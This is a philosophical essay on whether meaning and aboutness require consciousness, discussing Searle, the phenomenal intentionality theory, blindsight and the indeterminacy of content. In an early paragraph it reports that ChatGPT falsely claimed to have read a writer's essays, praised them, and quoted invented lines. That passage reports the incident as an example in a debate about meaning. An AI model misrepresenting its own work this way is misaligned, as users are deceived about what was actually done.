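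In *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, a contribution to the forum, Underwood (2023) takes the success of language models as support for the opposite tradition, in which twentieth-century theorists such as Roland Barthes and Michel Foucault located meaning in a shared system of language and not in individual speakers. Underwood adds, however, that models work better when developers train them to distinguish their own words from the user's and to treat a prompt as an instruction, so even models have to make inferences about speakers and intentions.

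According to Crooked Timber's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025), Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines* draws on the same tradition, in which signs get their meaning from their relations to other signs. This view may explain how a model can write so well after training on text alone. But it has the same problem as trying to learn Finnish from a Finnish dictionary alone, where every word is defined by more Finnish words. If some signs are about things in the world, such as mice and bridges, their meaning can't consist only of relations to other signs.

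Whether a text has meaning is a separate question from whether its producer means anything by it. Stone and Stojnić (2026) rely on this distinction in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They argue that the social conventions and mechanical processes behind human speech already make a chatbot's sentences meaningful, without the chatbot needing a mind or intentions. Even people sometimes produce words that differ from what they have in mind.

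Their main example is a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays it had not retrieved. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it insisted that it was, and quoted lines she had never written. We can call those answers false only if they have meaning. Someone who thinks the text is meaningless can reply that Guinzburg was misled by something that merely looked like English, but then it is hard to explain what was wrong with the answers.

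Stone and Stojnić's position seems more reasonable for sentences, but it gives little support to premise 3. If a sentence can have its ordinary meaning when nobody intends anything, its meaning is no evidence that whatever produced it interprets signs or acts for a purpose.

A similar confusion appears in law. In *Robotica* (2018), the legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover argue that American free speech protections should cover the output of programs such as Siri, because the people who receive it find it meaningful. Siraganian objects that a receiver's response can't make something speech. This objection is stronger against the idea that Siri speaks than against the idea that its sentences mean something in English, since a receiver may have noticed that meaning rather than created it.

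### Intention or consciousness

An intention need not be an experience, which matters because people who deny that machine text has meaning usually argue that there is no intention behind it. In *What if?*, a reply to a 2025 essay by Michaels, Bewes reports that Nicholas Brown defends Knapp and Michaels's idea of intention but denies that it has to be an event in the artist's mind. For Brown, the purposiveness of the work itself would count as intention. Katz points out that a student's essay may be an attempt to sound academic, though the student might not recognise this as her intention even if a teacher described it to her.

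Siraganian comes closest to requiring consciousness. She observes that an agent in law must consent and intend, which rules out anything unconscious or automatic. But this requirement seems to concern whether someone controls an act and agrees to it, and showing that it also involves felt experience would take a further argument. Underwood mentions that machine text has no "experiencing subject" behind it, but doesn't think this deprives the text of meaning.

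In 2021, Siraganian thought that computers still had no intentions, quoting Dennett's remark that the machines of the time lacked goals and any capacity for self-criticism. That reason is weaker now that models revise their own failed attempts at a task. Speaker's meaning requires more than this. Ward and colleagues' test could show whether a model explains something in order to inform the user, since a model with that aim should stop once it learns that the user already knows. It would be harder to show that the model also relies on the user recognising that aim, as someone does when showing Mr X a drawing rather than a photograph.

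## Whether unconscious states borrow their content from experience

Dretske's account of how a rat's brain state comes to represent a light doesn't mention experience. Supporters of the phenomenal intentionality theory think it therefore leaves out what makes a state about something. In their view, varying with the light and moving a paw doesn't make the state about the light, just as a doorbell's wiring isn't about visitors. If they are right, a rat that had no experiences could press the lever at exactly the right times without taking the light as a sign of anything.

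### Weak, moderate and strong forms

The theory starts from the idea that some aboutness consists in experience. Anyone who has the experience of seeing a red cube represents a red cube just by having it, whatever they have learned and whatever they do next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three claims about how far this kind of aboutness extends:

- Weak form: some states are about things in this way. Charles Siewert and David Chalmers accept this. By implication, so do Dretske and others who hold that experiences are themselves a kind of representation.
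- Moderate form: every state that is about something either is about it in this way or gets its aboutness at least partly from states that are. Searle, Brian Loar, Terence Horgan, John Tienson and Uriah Kriegel hold this view or something close to it.
- Strong form: all aboutness consists in experience. Relatively few philosophers go this far, but David Pitt, Katalin Farkas and Angela Mendelovici do.

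The weak form is compatible with premise 4, since experience could bring aboutness with it even if other things can too. The moderate and strong forms contradict the argument's conclusion that there is interpretation without consciousness. But as the encyclopedia defines them, they cover only states that actually exist. They rule out actual aboutness without experience but leave open whether it is coherent or possible, so a supporter can grant that creatures in some other possible world have it. Some arguments for the theory would prove more if they worked, because they try to show that only experience *could* make a state be about something.

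### The argument from experience

Horgan and Tienson (2002) begin by describing how ordinary experiences themselves present things as being a certain way. When you see a red pen on a table, you see the red as belonging to the pen, and the pen as lying in a certain place in the room. An amputee can feel a pain in a foot that is no longer there. Horgan and Tienson think conscious thoughts also present things as being a certain way. "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be a complaint about relatives who visit or about having to visit them. The words sound the same, but hearing them as one complaint feels different from hearing them as the other. Thoughts without words can have a feel too, as when someone in a workshop reaches for a tool in a cabinet while talking about philosophy.

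They then ask you to imagine a creature whose experiences match yours exactly throughout its life. You know nothing else about it, so it might be a brain in a vat that gets all its sensory signals from a computer. Suppose you both have the experience of seeing a picture hanging crooked.

1. Your experience is accurate only if there is a picture in front of you and it is crooked. The duplicate's experience has the same condition for accuracy, even if there are no pictures anywhere near its vat.
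2. The duplicate accepts what it seems to see, just as you do, so it shares your belief that the picture is crooked.
3. It also has the experience of wondering whether to cook meatloaf and of thinking that there is beer in the fridge, so it shares many of your other thoughts.
4. Experience is all that you and the duplicate are sure to have in common. Experience alone is therefore enough for a great deal of aboutness.

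Horgan and Tienson conclude that theories that base all content on evolution or learning are fundamentally mistaken. Their view also gives the answer many people want about Swampman, a copy of Davidson created by lightning. If the world looks and feels to Swampman as it did to Davidson, Swampman's thoughts have content from the first moment, even though he has no past.

Not everyone's experience fits the description. Wilson (2003), in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, reports thinking that George Bush was President and having images of a television speech. After a short break he had the same thought again and noticed nothing distinctive. Wilson also questions the brain in the vat, since some philosophers think that seeing requires a body that moves about in its surroundings. For them, a vat that sees is no easier to conceive than a box of air that sees. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan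 and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that there is too little reason to think that experience fixes even our beliefs about what we see.

Even if every step is sound, the argument shows only that experience is enough for aboutness, which is compatible with premise 4, the claim that experience isn't necessary for it. The argument also doesn't establish whether experience explains aboutness or the other way round. Brie Gertler made this objection to a similar argument of Siewert's, suggesting that states might have their feel because of what they represent.

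To show that experience is necessary, the theory's supporters have to argue that its rivals fail. One objection is that it is hard to see why a state's causes and effects should make it represent anything, whereas it is hard even to conceive of someone having a reddish experience without representing red. Another is that theories that identify what a state represents with what it tracks seem to give colour experiences the wrong content. Mendelovici and Bourget point out that our experiences of red track something like a surface's disposition to reflect light with a wavelength of around 650 nanometres, but we seem to see a vivid, warm quality, which looks like an entirely different property.

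This mismatch between what a state tracks and how things look to someone may be a real problem for tracking theories of how things look. It hardly affects a learner that feels nothing, because nothing looks any way to that learner. The more general complaint has some force, but Short tries to answer it with an account of the bear at the empty log, and an opponent needs to show what that account leaves out.

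### Searle's connection principle

Searle argues that unconscious states have no aboutness of their own. Suppose a woman thinks the evening star is beautiful and doesn't know that it is Venus. Her belief is about Venus, but only *as* the evening star. Searle calls this way of representing an object an aspectual shape. Perception has aspectual shape too, since we always see a table from some side. The woman keeps her belief in dreamless sleep, when, according to Searle, nothing is going on in her except neural activity. What then makes her belief represent Venus as the evening star rather than as Venus?

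Kriegel reconstructs Searle's answer as an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Some unconscious states really are about things.
2. Any state that is really about something has an aspectual shape.
3. So these unconscious states have aspectual shapes.
4. They do not have them in themselves, because they consist only of neural activity, and neural activity alone has no aspectual shape.
5. So they get their aspectual shapes from something else.
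6. The only possible source is the fact that, if the state were conscious, it would have that aspectual shape in itself.
7. So every unconscious state that is about something could be conscious.

Searle calls the conclusion the connection principle. He defends the first premise by pointing out that we explain people's behaviour by their unconscious beliefs, which would explain nothing if we meant it only as a metaphor. The fourth premise is the most controversial. If all the premises are true, the sleeping woman's belief is about the evening star because of what she would consciously think if she woke up. A learner with no capacity for experience would never think anything consciously, so its states would not be about anything, however well it learned.

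The principle would also exclude much of what cognitive scientists describe as unconscious representation, such as the rules of grammar that we follow but can't state. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether such states count as mental. They can use the rules to explain speech either way. But the question matters for the argument from learning, because it concludes that unfeeling creatures really do interpret things.

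### Replies to Searle

Fodor and Lepore argue in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that Searle never states the connection principle in a form that is both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. The principle might mean only that a creature that can never be conscious has no states about anything. They find this reading plausible at first sight, but psychologists can accept it because, as far as anyone knows, the unconscious states they study belong to creatures that are sometimes conscious.

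The principle threatens psychology only if it means that each particular unconscious state could have been conscious. But making a state conscious changes what it does, and may turn it into a different state. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, you can often guess its first letter and how many syllables it has. On a standard explanation, your representation of the word is active but below a threshold for consciousness, and you can say the word once the activity crosses that threshold. The effects below and above the threshold are so different that the particular state below it perhaps couldn't have been conscious, just as a particular whisper perhaps couldn't have been a shout.

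This objection does more to defend psychology than premise 4, because the version of the principle that Fodor and Lepore find plausible also rules out an unfeeling interpreter. Their other objection is more useful here. They say Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything except potential consciousness that would separate real aboutness from imitations, and that he never explains why consciousness should do this rather than relative humidity.

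Martin Davies suggests that Searle may be right about one kind of aboutness while cognitive science relies on another. An example of the second kind is the "2.5D sketch" in David Marr's theory of vision, an intermediate stage that records how far away surfaces are and how they slope. It seems to represent those surfaces, but nobody could become conscious of it in any ordinary sense of "could". Robert Van Gulick replies to Searle that his notion of aspectual shape already includes the idea of consciousness, and that on a more neutral notion unconscious states might have aspectual shapes too.

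Animal behaviour suggests what a more neutral notion could be. Suppose a rat has learned that a black door and a white door each lead to a cup of food, but not that they lead to the same cup. It goes through the black door, finds the cup empty, and then tries the white door. The rat seems to treat one cup in two ways, much as the woman treats one planet as two objects, the evening star and another in the morning sky. We can describe this without saying that the rat feels anything. Searle answers that behaviour, however complex, never settles exactly how a creature represents something. If this argument from determinacy works, it counts against the rat example whether or not Searle's fourth premise is true.

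Kriegel, who has some sympathy with Searle's conclusion, asks what gives a *conscious* thought its aspectual shape. Searle doesn't say, and Kriegel thinks Searle faces a dilemma. If the source is some subtle natural relation between the woman's neurons and the evening star, there seems to be no reason why the neurons couldn't have the same relation to it while she is asleep. If the source is something beyond nature, Searle's argument depends on rejecting any scientific explanation of aboutness, and few of his opponents will do that.

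The dilemma doesn't refute Searle, because the natural relation might be one that only conscious states can have, and it might even be what makes them conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the phenomenal intentionality theory is strictly compatible with theories that explain aboutness by tracking or causal role, because consciousness itself might consist in one of these. But Kriegel is surely right that Searle would have to give a reason to think unconscious states can't have the relation. Without one, the fourth premise mostly restates the conclusion.

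### Presence to a subject

The philosopher Colin McGinn has an argument that avoids this dilemma. Seeing a laptop consciously presents the laptop *to someone*, whereas an unconscious trace in the brain merely corresponds to it. Kriegel compares the trace to footprints in snow, which carry information about a thief's route even if nobody notices them. McGinn argues that a state is about something in its own right only if it presents its object to a subject, and that only conscious states do this. Science might one day explain how conscious states present objects to a subject without showing that unconscious states do so too.

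The smell of rotting wood guides the bear in a search that can go well or badly for it, whereas footprints do nothing for the snow. This seems to give a clear sense in which the smell indicates grubs *to the bear*. Kriegel, in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, considers a similar reply based on Millikan's theory, in which a sign represents something to whatever uses it. He objects that the user could be a mere subsystem of the brain, while McGinn means a whole subject. That part of the objection doesn't apply to the bear, which is a whole animal.

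The remaining claim is that the presence must be felt. Kriegel admits that it is hard to find a clear argument for this in the literature, and that its appeal comes mainly from reflecting on our own experience. Such reflection can show us what conscious aboutness is like, but not that it is the only kind, because we can't reflect on states that we don't experience.

### Three ways to borrow content

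A supporter of the moderate form has to explain how unconscious states get content from conscious ones. For example, the tenant still believes that her landlord is in Spain while she is in dreamless sleep. The table compares three explanations.

| What gives the belief its content | The sleeping tenant | A learner that has never had an experience |
|---|---|---|
| A disposition to have experiences | If someone woke her and asked, she would consciously think that he is in Spain | Its states are about nothing |
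| Links to experiences | The belief interacts with her conscious thoughts and perceptions | Its states are about nothing |
| An ideal interpreter | A perfectly rational interpreter who knew all the other facts would credit her with the belief | Its states can be about things |

Searle holds the first view. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke has objected that such dispositions aren't enough. A man may sincerely think, whenever the subject comes up, that women are as able as men, yet regularly pass over better-qualified women when hiring. We would naturally say that he unconsciously believes something else. His behaviour seems to partly determine what he believes, as a defender of the argument from learning would expect.

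On the second view, held by Loar and by Horgan and George Graham, an unconscious belief gets its content from its place in a web of inferences that includes conscious states. If the tenant unconsciously believes that the landlord is in Spain, and consciously thinks that nobody in Spain can mend her door today, she may find herself thinking that he can't mend it. This view can allow that Marr's sketches have content, because they contribute to conscious sight even though they never become conscious.

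The encyclopedia also reports David Bourget's argument that low-level systems don't seem to represent anything once removed from the organism. The severed spinal cord that learned to keep a leg up is close to a real case. A reader who doubts that the cord represents the leg's position may find the second view attractive. But the cord has also lost its connection with the rest of the animal's behaviour, and the doubt could come from that loss and have nothing to do with experience.

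The third view's interpreter comes from Kriegel's later work. It has conscious experiences, knows everything about the physical world and about everyone's experiences, and ascribes whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of a creature. Since this interpreter only has to be possible, neither the creature it interprets nor anything else in that creature's world needs to have experiences. The interpreter would presumably ascribe an expectation of pellets to an unfeeling outcome learner that stops pressing when pellets lose their value. It would have much less reason to ascribe one to the value learner.

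On the third view, experience would still be the source of all aboutness, but a learner could have states about food without ever having an experience, which is enough for premise 4. Kriegel had drawn the opposite conclusion in 2003, while developing McGinn's ideas, that in a world where nobody is conscious no organism's states are about anything. He reached it because the earlier argument required someone to actually make a conscious interpretation. The moderate form of the theory therefore does not by itself refute the argument from learning. It also matters whose experience the content comes from, and whether that experience has to exist.

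Supporters of the strong form reject borrowing. Galen Strawson says that the sleeping tenant has a belief only in the sense that she is disposed to have certain conscious thoughts, and that having it doesn't put her in any state with content. Kriegel describes a similar position on animals. On this view, a fish that flees from a whale is in a state that carries information about the whale, and the information explains its flight, but if the fish is never conscious, its state isn't about anything.

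This explanation works better when a whale is present. If the fish flees from the shadow of a boat, its state carries no information about a whale, because there isn't one. If we say, as Dretske does of the rat, that the state is failing to perform its function, then the state is directed at something absent, which is how Brentano described aboutness.

Piccinini, in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, objects more bluntly that the theory is a nonstarter as a general account of aboutness because so much aboutness is unconscious and the theory ignores it. Mendelovici, replying on the same page for herself and Bourget, distinguishes the representation that brain scientists talk about from the aboutness we notice when we think that 2 + 2 = 4 or see a blue cup. The two might turn out to be the same, but Piccinini would need to show that. This demand is fair, but it applies to both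 sides, because picking out aboutness by pointing to conscious examples does not show whether consciousness is essential to it.

### Blindsight

A person who responded accurately to things without experiencing them would be a real example of what the theory's supporters doubt. The best-known candidates are people with blindsight. Damage to the primary visual cortex, the main entry point for visual signals to the cortex, has left them blind in part or all of their visual field, but they can still respond to things there. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, known as DB, who said he saw nothing in most of the left half of his visual field after an operation. When they made him guess, he could point to lights there and tell vertical lines from horizontal ones far better than chance. He was astonished to learn how well he had done.

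Patients make forced guesses only when an experimenter insists. De Gelder and colleagues (2008), in *Intact Navigation Skills After Bilateral Loss of Striate Cortex*, report something closer to ordinary action. They studied TN, a man who was clinically blind across his whole visual field because two strokes had destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of his brain. They asked him to walk down a long corridor without his stick, and put boxes and other barriers in his way. He walked round all of them without being aware that they were there.

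By Short's definition, TN's sidestep interprets the light from a box as a sign of an obstacle. He steps aside to get down the corridor, his response depends on a connection between such light and solid objects, and stepping aside would be the right thing to do if there were an obstacle. The conditioning experiments with masked symbols produced no example this clear, and people in them mostly failed to learn.

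Ian Phillips doubts that blindsight is unconscious. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), he argues that patients have faint, abnormal visual experiences that they are reluctant to call seeing. Some patients do report something, and one much-studied patient, GY, compared a moving target to a black shadow on a black background.

Reluctance can also produce the main experimental result, as a standard model of detection shows. Suppose each moment produces an inner signal that varies randomly. Its average strength is 0 without a light and 1.5 with one, and its standard deviation is 1 in both cases. A cautious patient says "yes, I saw something" only when the signal exceeds 3, and so reports about 7% of the lights. If the experimenter instead presents two intervals and asks which one contained a light, the patient picks the interval with the stronger signal and is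 right about 86% of the time. The same signal produces both the denials and the accurate guesses, and it could be a faint experience.

Experimenters can allow for caution by calculating sensitivity separately from each kind of answer. If caution were the whole explanation, the two figures should match. Azzopardi and Cowey (1997), in *Is Blindsight Like Normal, Near-Threshold Vision?*, found that GY was more sensitive to stationary patterns when choosing between intervals than when saying whether a pattern had appeared. People with normal sight showed no such difference when looking at very faint patterns. This counts against treating blindsight as ordinary faint vision plus caution, but it isn't decisive, because a standard of caution that drifted from trial to trial would also lower the sensitivity calculated from yes-or-no answers.

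In their 2021 reply to Phillips, Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau accept that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli, but argue that this awareness is much worse than the patients' ability to discriminate would lead us to expect. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, but it is weaker than the claim that these patients see without any experience. TN's walk doesn't settle the matter, because the evidence that he had no experience of the boxes is that he reported none. Bourget and Pitt even allow that people may have experiences they are unaware of.

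But if TN had no visual experience of the boxes, a supporter of the strong form would have to say that the states that guided him round the boxes were not about them. The case is easier to explain on the moderate form. TN had normal sight before his strokes, so Searle can say that TN's visual states would have been conscious if the damage had not prevented it. On the view that content comes from links to experience, it matters that these states helped him carry out a walk he had consciously decided to take.

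## Whether behaviour and history can fix one exact content

TN, the blind man who walked round the boxes, may have had states that represented boxes, solid surfaces or just places where he couldn't walk. Any of these contents would have produced the same steps. Searle and others think that behaviour always leaves open which content a state has, and that causes and history don't settle it either. But our own thoughts seem to have exact contents. If they do, something else must make them exact, and the obvious candidate is experience.

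### Rabbits and sums

The best-known example comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist notices that speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the natural translation, but "undetached rabbit part", meaning an ear, leg or other piece still attached to a rabbit, fits the same occasions. The problem also applies to thoughts. As Pitt (2024) points out in *The Quality of Thought*, anything causally connected with rabbits must also be causally connected with undetached rabbit parts, so causes can't determine which of the two a thought is about.

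Counting seems to help settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part", because one rabbit has many parts. Quine answered that a linguist could translate the counting words differently too, so that "the same gavagai" means "part of the same rabbit".

Mendelovici and Bourget give a more general argument of this kind about symbols in the brain. Suppose "a" stands for the dog Rex, "b" for the cat Tom, and "F" for dogs. Now let "a" stand for Tom, "b" for Rex, and "F" for a group containing Tom and every dog except Rex. On both interpretations, "a is F" is true and "b is F" is false. If we make the same swap throughout, every sentence keeps its truth value, so the logical relations among the symbols can't show which interpretation is right. One could reply that dogs form a natural group and the second group doesn't, but Mendelovici and Bourget see no reason why natural groups should determine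 what a symbol means. The argument is weaker against an account based on learning, which can also appeal to the fact that Rex, not Tom, has usually caused "a".

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises the problem for arithmetic. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant "quus", which works like this:

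*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Her earlier answers fit both functions, since 30 plus 20 and 30 quus 20 are both 50. But 68 quus 57 is 5, so if she had meant quus, answering 125 would be a mistake.

The sceptic can accept that she was always disposed to answer 125 but deny that this made her mean plus, because the same disposition fits a function that differs from addition only at numbers too long for anyone to work with. Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, calls this the problem of finitude, since our dispositions cover only a limited range of the numbers that addition covers.

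### From open contents to experience

George Graham, Horgan and Tienson use these cases to argue that experience determines what we think. In a slightly shortened form of Pautz's reconstruction, the argument runs:

1. There are determinate facts about what we believe and mean. Someone can think about a rabbit and not about undetached rabbit parts.
2. The physical facts, including behaviour, causes and history, do not settle these facts.
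3. If the physical facts do not settle them, only the experience of thinking can.
4. So the experience of thinking settles what we believe and mean.

On this view, what it is like to think "there's a rabbit" differs from what it is like to think "there's a collection of undetached rabbit parts".

A creature that feels nothing has only its behaviour, causes and history to settle what its states represent. If step 2 is true, some questions about what they represent have no answer. To conclude that the creature interprets nothing, we would also need the premise that a state must have one exact content to be about anything. Simple animals are a good test of this premise.

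### What the frog's signal represents

When a small, dark object moves past a frog, a state of its brain makes the frog snap at it. This state might represent a fly, food, or only a small, dark, moving thing. Karl Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, explains that these candidates form a series. The frog tracks small, dark, moving things in order to catch flies, and it catches flies in order to eat.

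Suppose the signal occurs 100 times, always for a small, dark, moving thing. Eighty are flies, five of them poisonous, and the other 20 are drifting seeds.

| If the signal represents | It is true | It is false |
|---|---|---|
| A small, dark, moving thing | 100 times | Never |
| A fly | 80 times | 20 times |
| Food | 75 times | 25 times |

The frog's signal is true most often if it represents a small, dark, moving thing, but its being true helps the frog most if it represents food.

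Millikan takes the content of the frog's signal to be food, because the mechanism that catches prey survived by feeding the frog's ancestors. The prey's small size and dark colour did not nourish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* applies the same reasoning to the frog as to the beavers' tail slaps.

The philosopher Karen Neander objects that Millikan's reasoning leads to contents even more specific than food. Male hoverflies chase females, but this behaviour was passed on only through females that were fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs. By this reasoning, a male that chases a female about to be eaten by a bat would seem to be misrepresenting her.

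Neander relies instead on what the animal can detect. Frogs can't distinguish a fly from a pellet of the right size, so on this account the signal represents a small, dark, moving thing, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no error. This answer has the opposite problem, because the frog detects the object by means of a pattern of light on its retina, and it is hard to say why the signal doesn't represent that pattern. According to Bergman, many critics think that Neander's attempt to solve this fails.

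*How Frogs See the World* proposes to settle such disputes by asking which content fits our best scientific explanations of the animal's behaviour. It concludes that the content should include being small, dark and moving, but not being food. That seems right for predicting what a frog will snap at, but we have to mention food to explain why frogs snap at anything.

Dretske's answer is the most useful one for the argument from learning. Some bacteria need mud without oxygen, and tiny magnets inside them pull them down towards it. A bar magnet held above them can lead them up into water with oxygen, which kills them. This is an error if their magnets indicate where the mud is, but not if they indicate only the direction of the local magnetic field. In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents the distant thing, such as the mud, only if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect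 it. A bear that learns to find grubs by smell, then by sound, then by the look of the bark uses signs that have little in common except their connection with grubs.

The encyclopedia reports that philosophers dispute whether requiring an ability to learn new signs can fix one exact content. One could still say that the bear's state represents "this smell, or that sound, or that look". Dretske replies that this list has no end, because the bear could always learn another sign. The requirement would also mean that senses that work without learning have no determinate content, and by 1988 Dretske seemed to have dropped it as a general requirement.

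Bergman thinks there is no single right answer about the frog. Philosophers can't even agree on which answer a good theory should give, and he thinks the best explanation is that the content really is indeterminate. Their disagreement is not strong evidence by itself, since philosophers also disagree about questions that have answers. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* treats indeterminacy as a problem that still needs a solution, and as a main reason people suspect that no scientific account of content will succeed.

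Bergman's comparison with vague words is more persuasive. Nobody can say exactly how much hair a man must lose to be bald, but "bald" still has a meaning and is plainly false of someone with a full head of hair. The frog's signal similarly has a limited range of possible contents, which excludes a distant helicopter. A frog that understood language would still know where to aim its tongue if it heard a sentence with the same range of meanings.

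### What training can separate

If an animal can learn, an experimenter can narrow the range of possible contents. For the bear at the log, these are the things it might take the smell of rotting wood to be a sign of.

| Is it grubs or | Can one occur without the other? | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| beetles? | Yes | Offer logs that contain only beetles, with a smell of their own |
| the rot itself? | Yes | Offer rotten logs that never contain grubs |
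| food in general? | Yes | Make the bear averse to grubs but not to other food |
| undetached grub parts? | No | None |

Training can also create a new distinction. A bear that at first treated grubs and beetles alike may learn to tell their logs apart once only grubs are worth the effort. To find out what the smell originally indicated, the experimenter has to look at the bear's first responses, before their results change its habits.

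Any log that contains grubs also contains undetached grub parts, and vice versa, so no training could teach a bear to respond to one and not the other. For the same reason, no attempt to find food could succeed under one description and fail under the other. Short looks for the most specific object that the bear's history supports, but that history supports both descriptions equally.

Kripke's problem also arises for bears. The smell might be a sign of "grubs in the first thousand logs and beetles after that". If the bear has clawed only 200 logs, its history fits this content as well as it fits "grubs". Bergman, following Millikan, replies that a content must help to explain past success. Grubs explain why the habit lasted, and adding "beetles after that" explains nothing more. But the content "undetached grub parts" also passes this test, because those parts fed the bear exactly as the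 grubs did.

If a sceptic could extend the bear's past in any way, nothing the bear did next would count as a mistake, and it couldn't be interpreting anything. But if the only remaining choice is between grubs and undetached grub parts, the bear has made a mistake either way when the log is empty.

Kriegel notes that the state of the fish that flees from a whale may likewise be indeterminate between a whale and undetached whale parts. It is hard to argue from this that the state isn't really about anything, because Pitt, who holds that all content is experience, accepts a similar lack of precision in conscious perception. He says that a perception of an elephant is also a perception of a collection of undetached elephant parts, and that this is not a problem. If a conscious perception can be of an elephant without excluding its parts, the same lack of precision can't show that the bear's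 response isn't about grubs. Pitt would still deny content to an unfeeling bear because it has no experience. But the argument from determinacy was supposed to give a reason to believe that content requires experience, so it can't assume this.

### Whether our own thoughts are exact

Quine denied that there is a fact about whether even an English speaker means rabbits or undetached rabbit parts by "rabbit". Pitt finds this incredible. He argues that we know by introspection what we are thinking about, and that if we couldn't tell the two contents apart, Quine's problem would never have occurred to us.

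This is a good reply for someone who compares the two thoughts. It is less clear that a child who has never heard of undetached rabbit parts has a thought that excludes them.

Pautz also doubts that introspection can settle the matter. Imagine a community physically identical to ours, whose members have the same sensory experiences as we do but no special experience of thinking. Its philosophers would say, as sincerely as ours, that their thoughts obviously have exact contents. Anyone who thinks the experience of thinking makes contents exact must say these philosophers are wrong. Being sure that our thoughts have exact contents is therefore weak evidence that they do.

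Pautz mentions the possibility that simple beliefs about what we see have exact content while beliefs about electrons or arithmetic do not. This is hard to accept for arithmetic, since people think they mean addition for all numbers, including those nobody will ever write down.

Bergman thinks thoughts can have exact contents even if the frog's signal doesn't, because we use thoughts in inferences. Someone who can think "that's a fly, but it isn't food" has separated two contents that the frog can't. This explanation doesn't involve experience. It works well for flies and food, but it isn't obvious that it would separate rabbits from their parts or plus from quus, because in those cases the sceptic reinterprets the inferences as well.

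### The dispute over the experience of thinking

Step 3 assumes that thoughts have a phenomenal character of their own, beyond images, inner speech and emotions. Galen Strawson compares a person who speaks only French with a person who speaks only English as both listen to the news in French. Their experiences clearly differ, and Strawson thinks the difference includes an experience of understanding. Philosophers who reject this assumption reply that the difference may come from the listeners' images and feelings, and from how they hear the sounds.

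Mendelovici tries to rule out such differences with two shapes that both look like circles, one with a thousand sides and one with a million. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of the case, you look at the million-sided shape and correctly think that it is a "megagon", while someone else looks at the thousand-sided shape and mistakenly uses the same word for it. The two of you probably have the same images and hear the same inner word, so any difference in your experience must come from the thought. The weakness of the case is that nobody can compare two people's experiences by introspection.

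Pitt has a different argument, based on self-knowledge. We can usually tell which thought we are having without working it out, and Pitt thinks we can do this only because each thought has its own phenomenal character. Joseph Levine replies that we might form correct beliefs about our thoughts without inferring them from anything. Pautz's imagined community supports Levine. One of its members sees a tomato, says inwardly "that's a round tomato", and agrees at once that he believes it, so he seems to know his own mind as directly as we do.

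Even some supporters of the phenomenal intentionality theory think the experience of thinking is too thin to fix a thought's exact content. Mendelovici, for example, holds that thoughts have much less content than we normally assume. Bailey and Richards doubt that experience determines any content outside perception.

Even if adding does have its own feel, it remains puzzling how a feeling could make 125 the right answer to a sum the person had never considered. Kripke compared such experiences to feelings with no object, like a general depression. Pitt answers that the experience of thinking is the content itself, rather than something that accompanies the content and needs interpreting. He takes its relation to what it describes to be basic, so we shouldn't expect an explanation of it.

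That makes the theory hard to refute, but it also weakens the case that content depends on experience. If a basic relation is acceptable, someone could say that thoughts simply have their contents, with or without a phenomenal character. Step 3 omits this alternative, which goes back to Brentano and for which Pautz cites Paul Boghossian.

White, in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, calls earlier claims that experience makes content determinate "largely programmatic" and tries to show in more detail how it could. Attention and Gestalt principles, such as our tendency to see dots that are close together as a group, change what an experience is like, and White argues that these changes help determine what we perceive. The examples concern perception, so they don't help settle whether someone means plus or quus.

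Pautz's own view should worry a defender of premise 4 more. He denies that there is a special experience of thinking, but holds that *sensory* experience is the source of all determinate content. On his view, sensory experience already represents the world, and this, together with how our other states function, is enough to make our thoughts as exact as they are. So refuting Pitt would not show that a creature without experience could think as exactly as we do.

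### Dualism

If every physical fact leaves open whether someone means plus or quus, but she does mean plus, then something that isn't physical must settle it. Graham, Horgan and Tienson accept that their position may amount to dualism, the view that the mind is not wholly physical. The phenomenal intentionality theory implies dualism only in combination with step 2.

Someone might try to avoid dualism by identifying the experience of thinking that two plus two is four with a brain state. A physical fact would then settle the content, so step 2 would be false. Pautz responds that the same brain state could have no connection with counting in another creature, or could play the role that the thought "five plus five is ten" plays in us. It would be absurd to say that such a creature was thinking that two plus two is four.

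Kriegel's later theory identifies the relevant experience with a kind of tracking. But it then has to explain how tracking distinguishes rabbits from their parts, which is the problem that experience was supposed to solve.

Pitt recommends agnosticism about the mind-body problem. He thinks we know what we are thinking more securely than we know that everything is physical, so we should keep the first belief even if we can't reconcile it with the second. A physicalist will do the opposite and reject step 2. Pautz points out that Graham, Horgan and Tienson neither refute the existing physicalist answers one by one nor show that all such answers must fail. But physicalists haven't agreed on an answer, and dualism might be true, in which case this consequence would be no objection.

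Even if the argument from determinacy succeeds, it rules out less than its supporters need. Nothing would settle whether an unfeeling bear's response was about grubs or undetached grub parts, but the bear could still take the smell as a sign that the log contains something other than beetles or seeds, be wrong about a particular log, and learn from the mistake. The argument would rule out unconscious thought as exact as ours seems to be, such as an unfeeling mathematician's thought about plus rather than quus.
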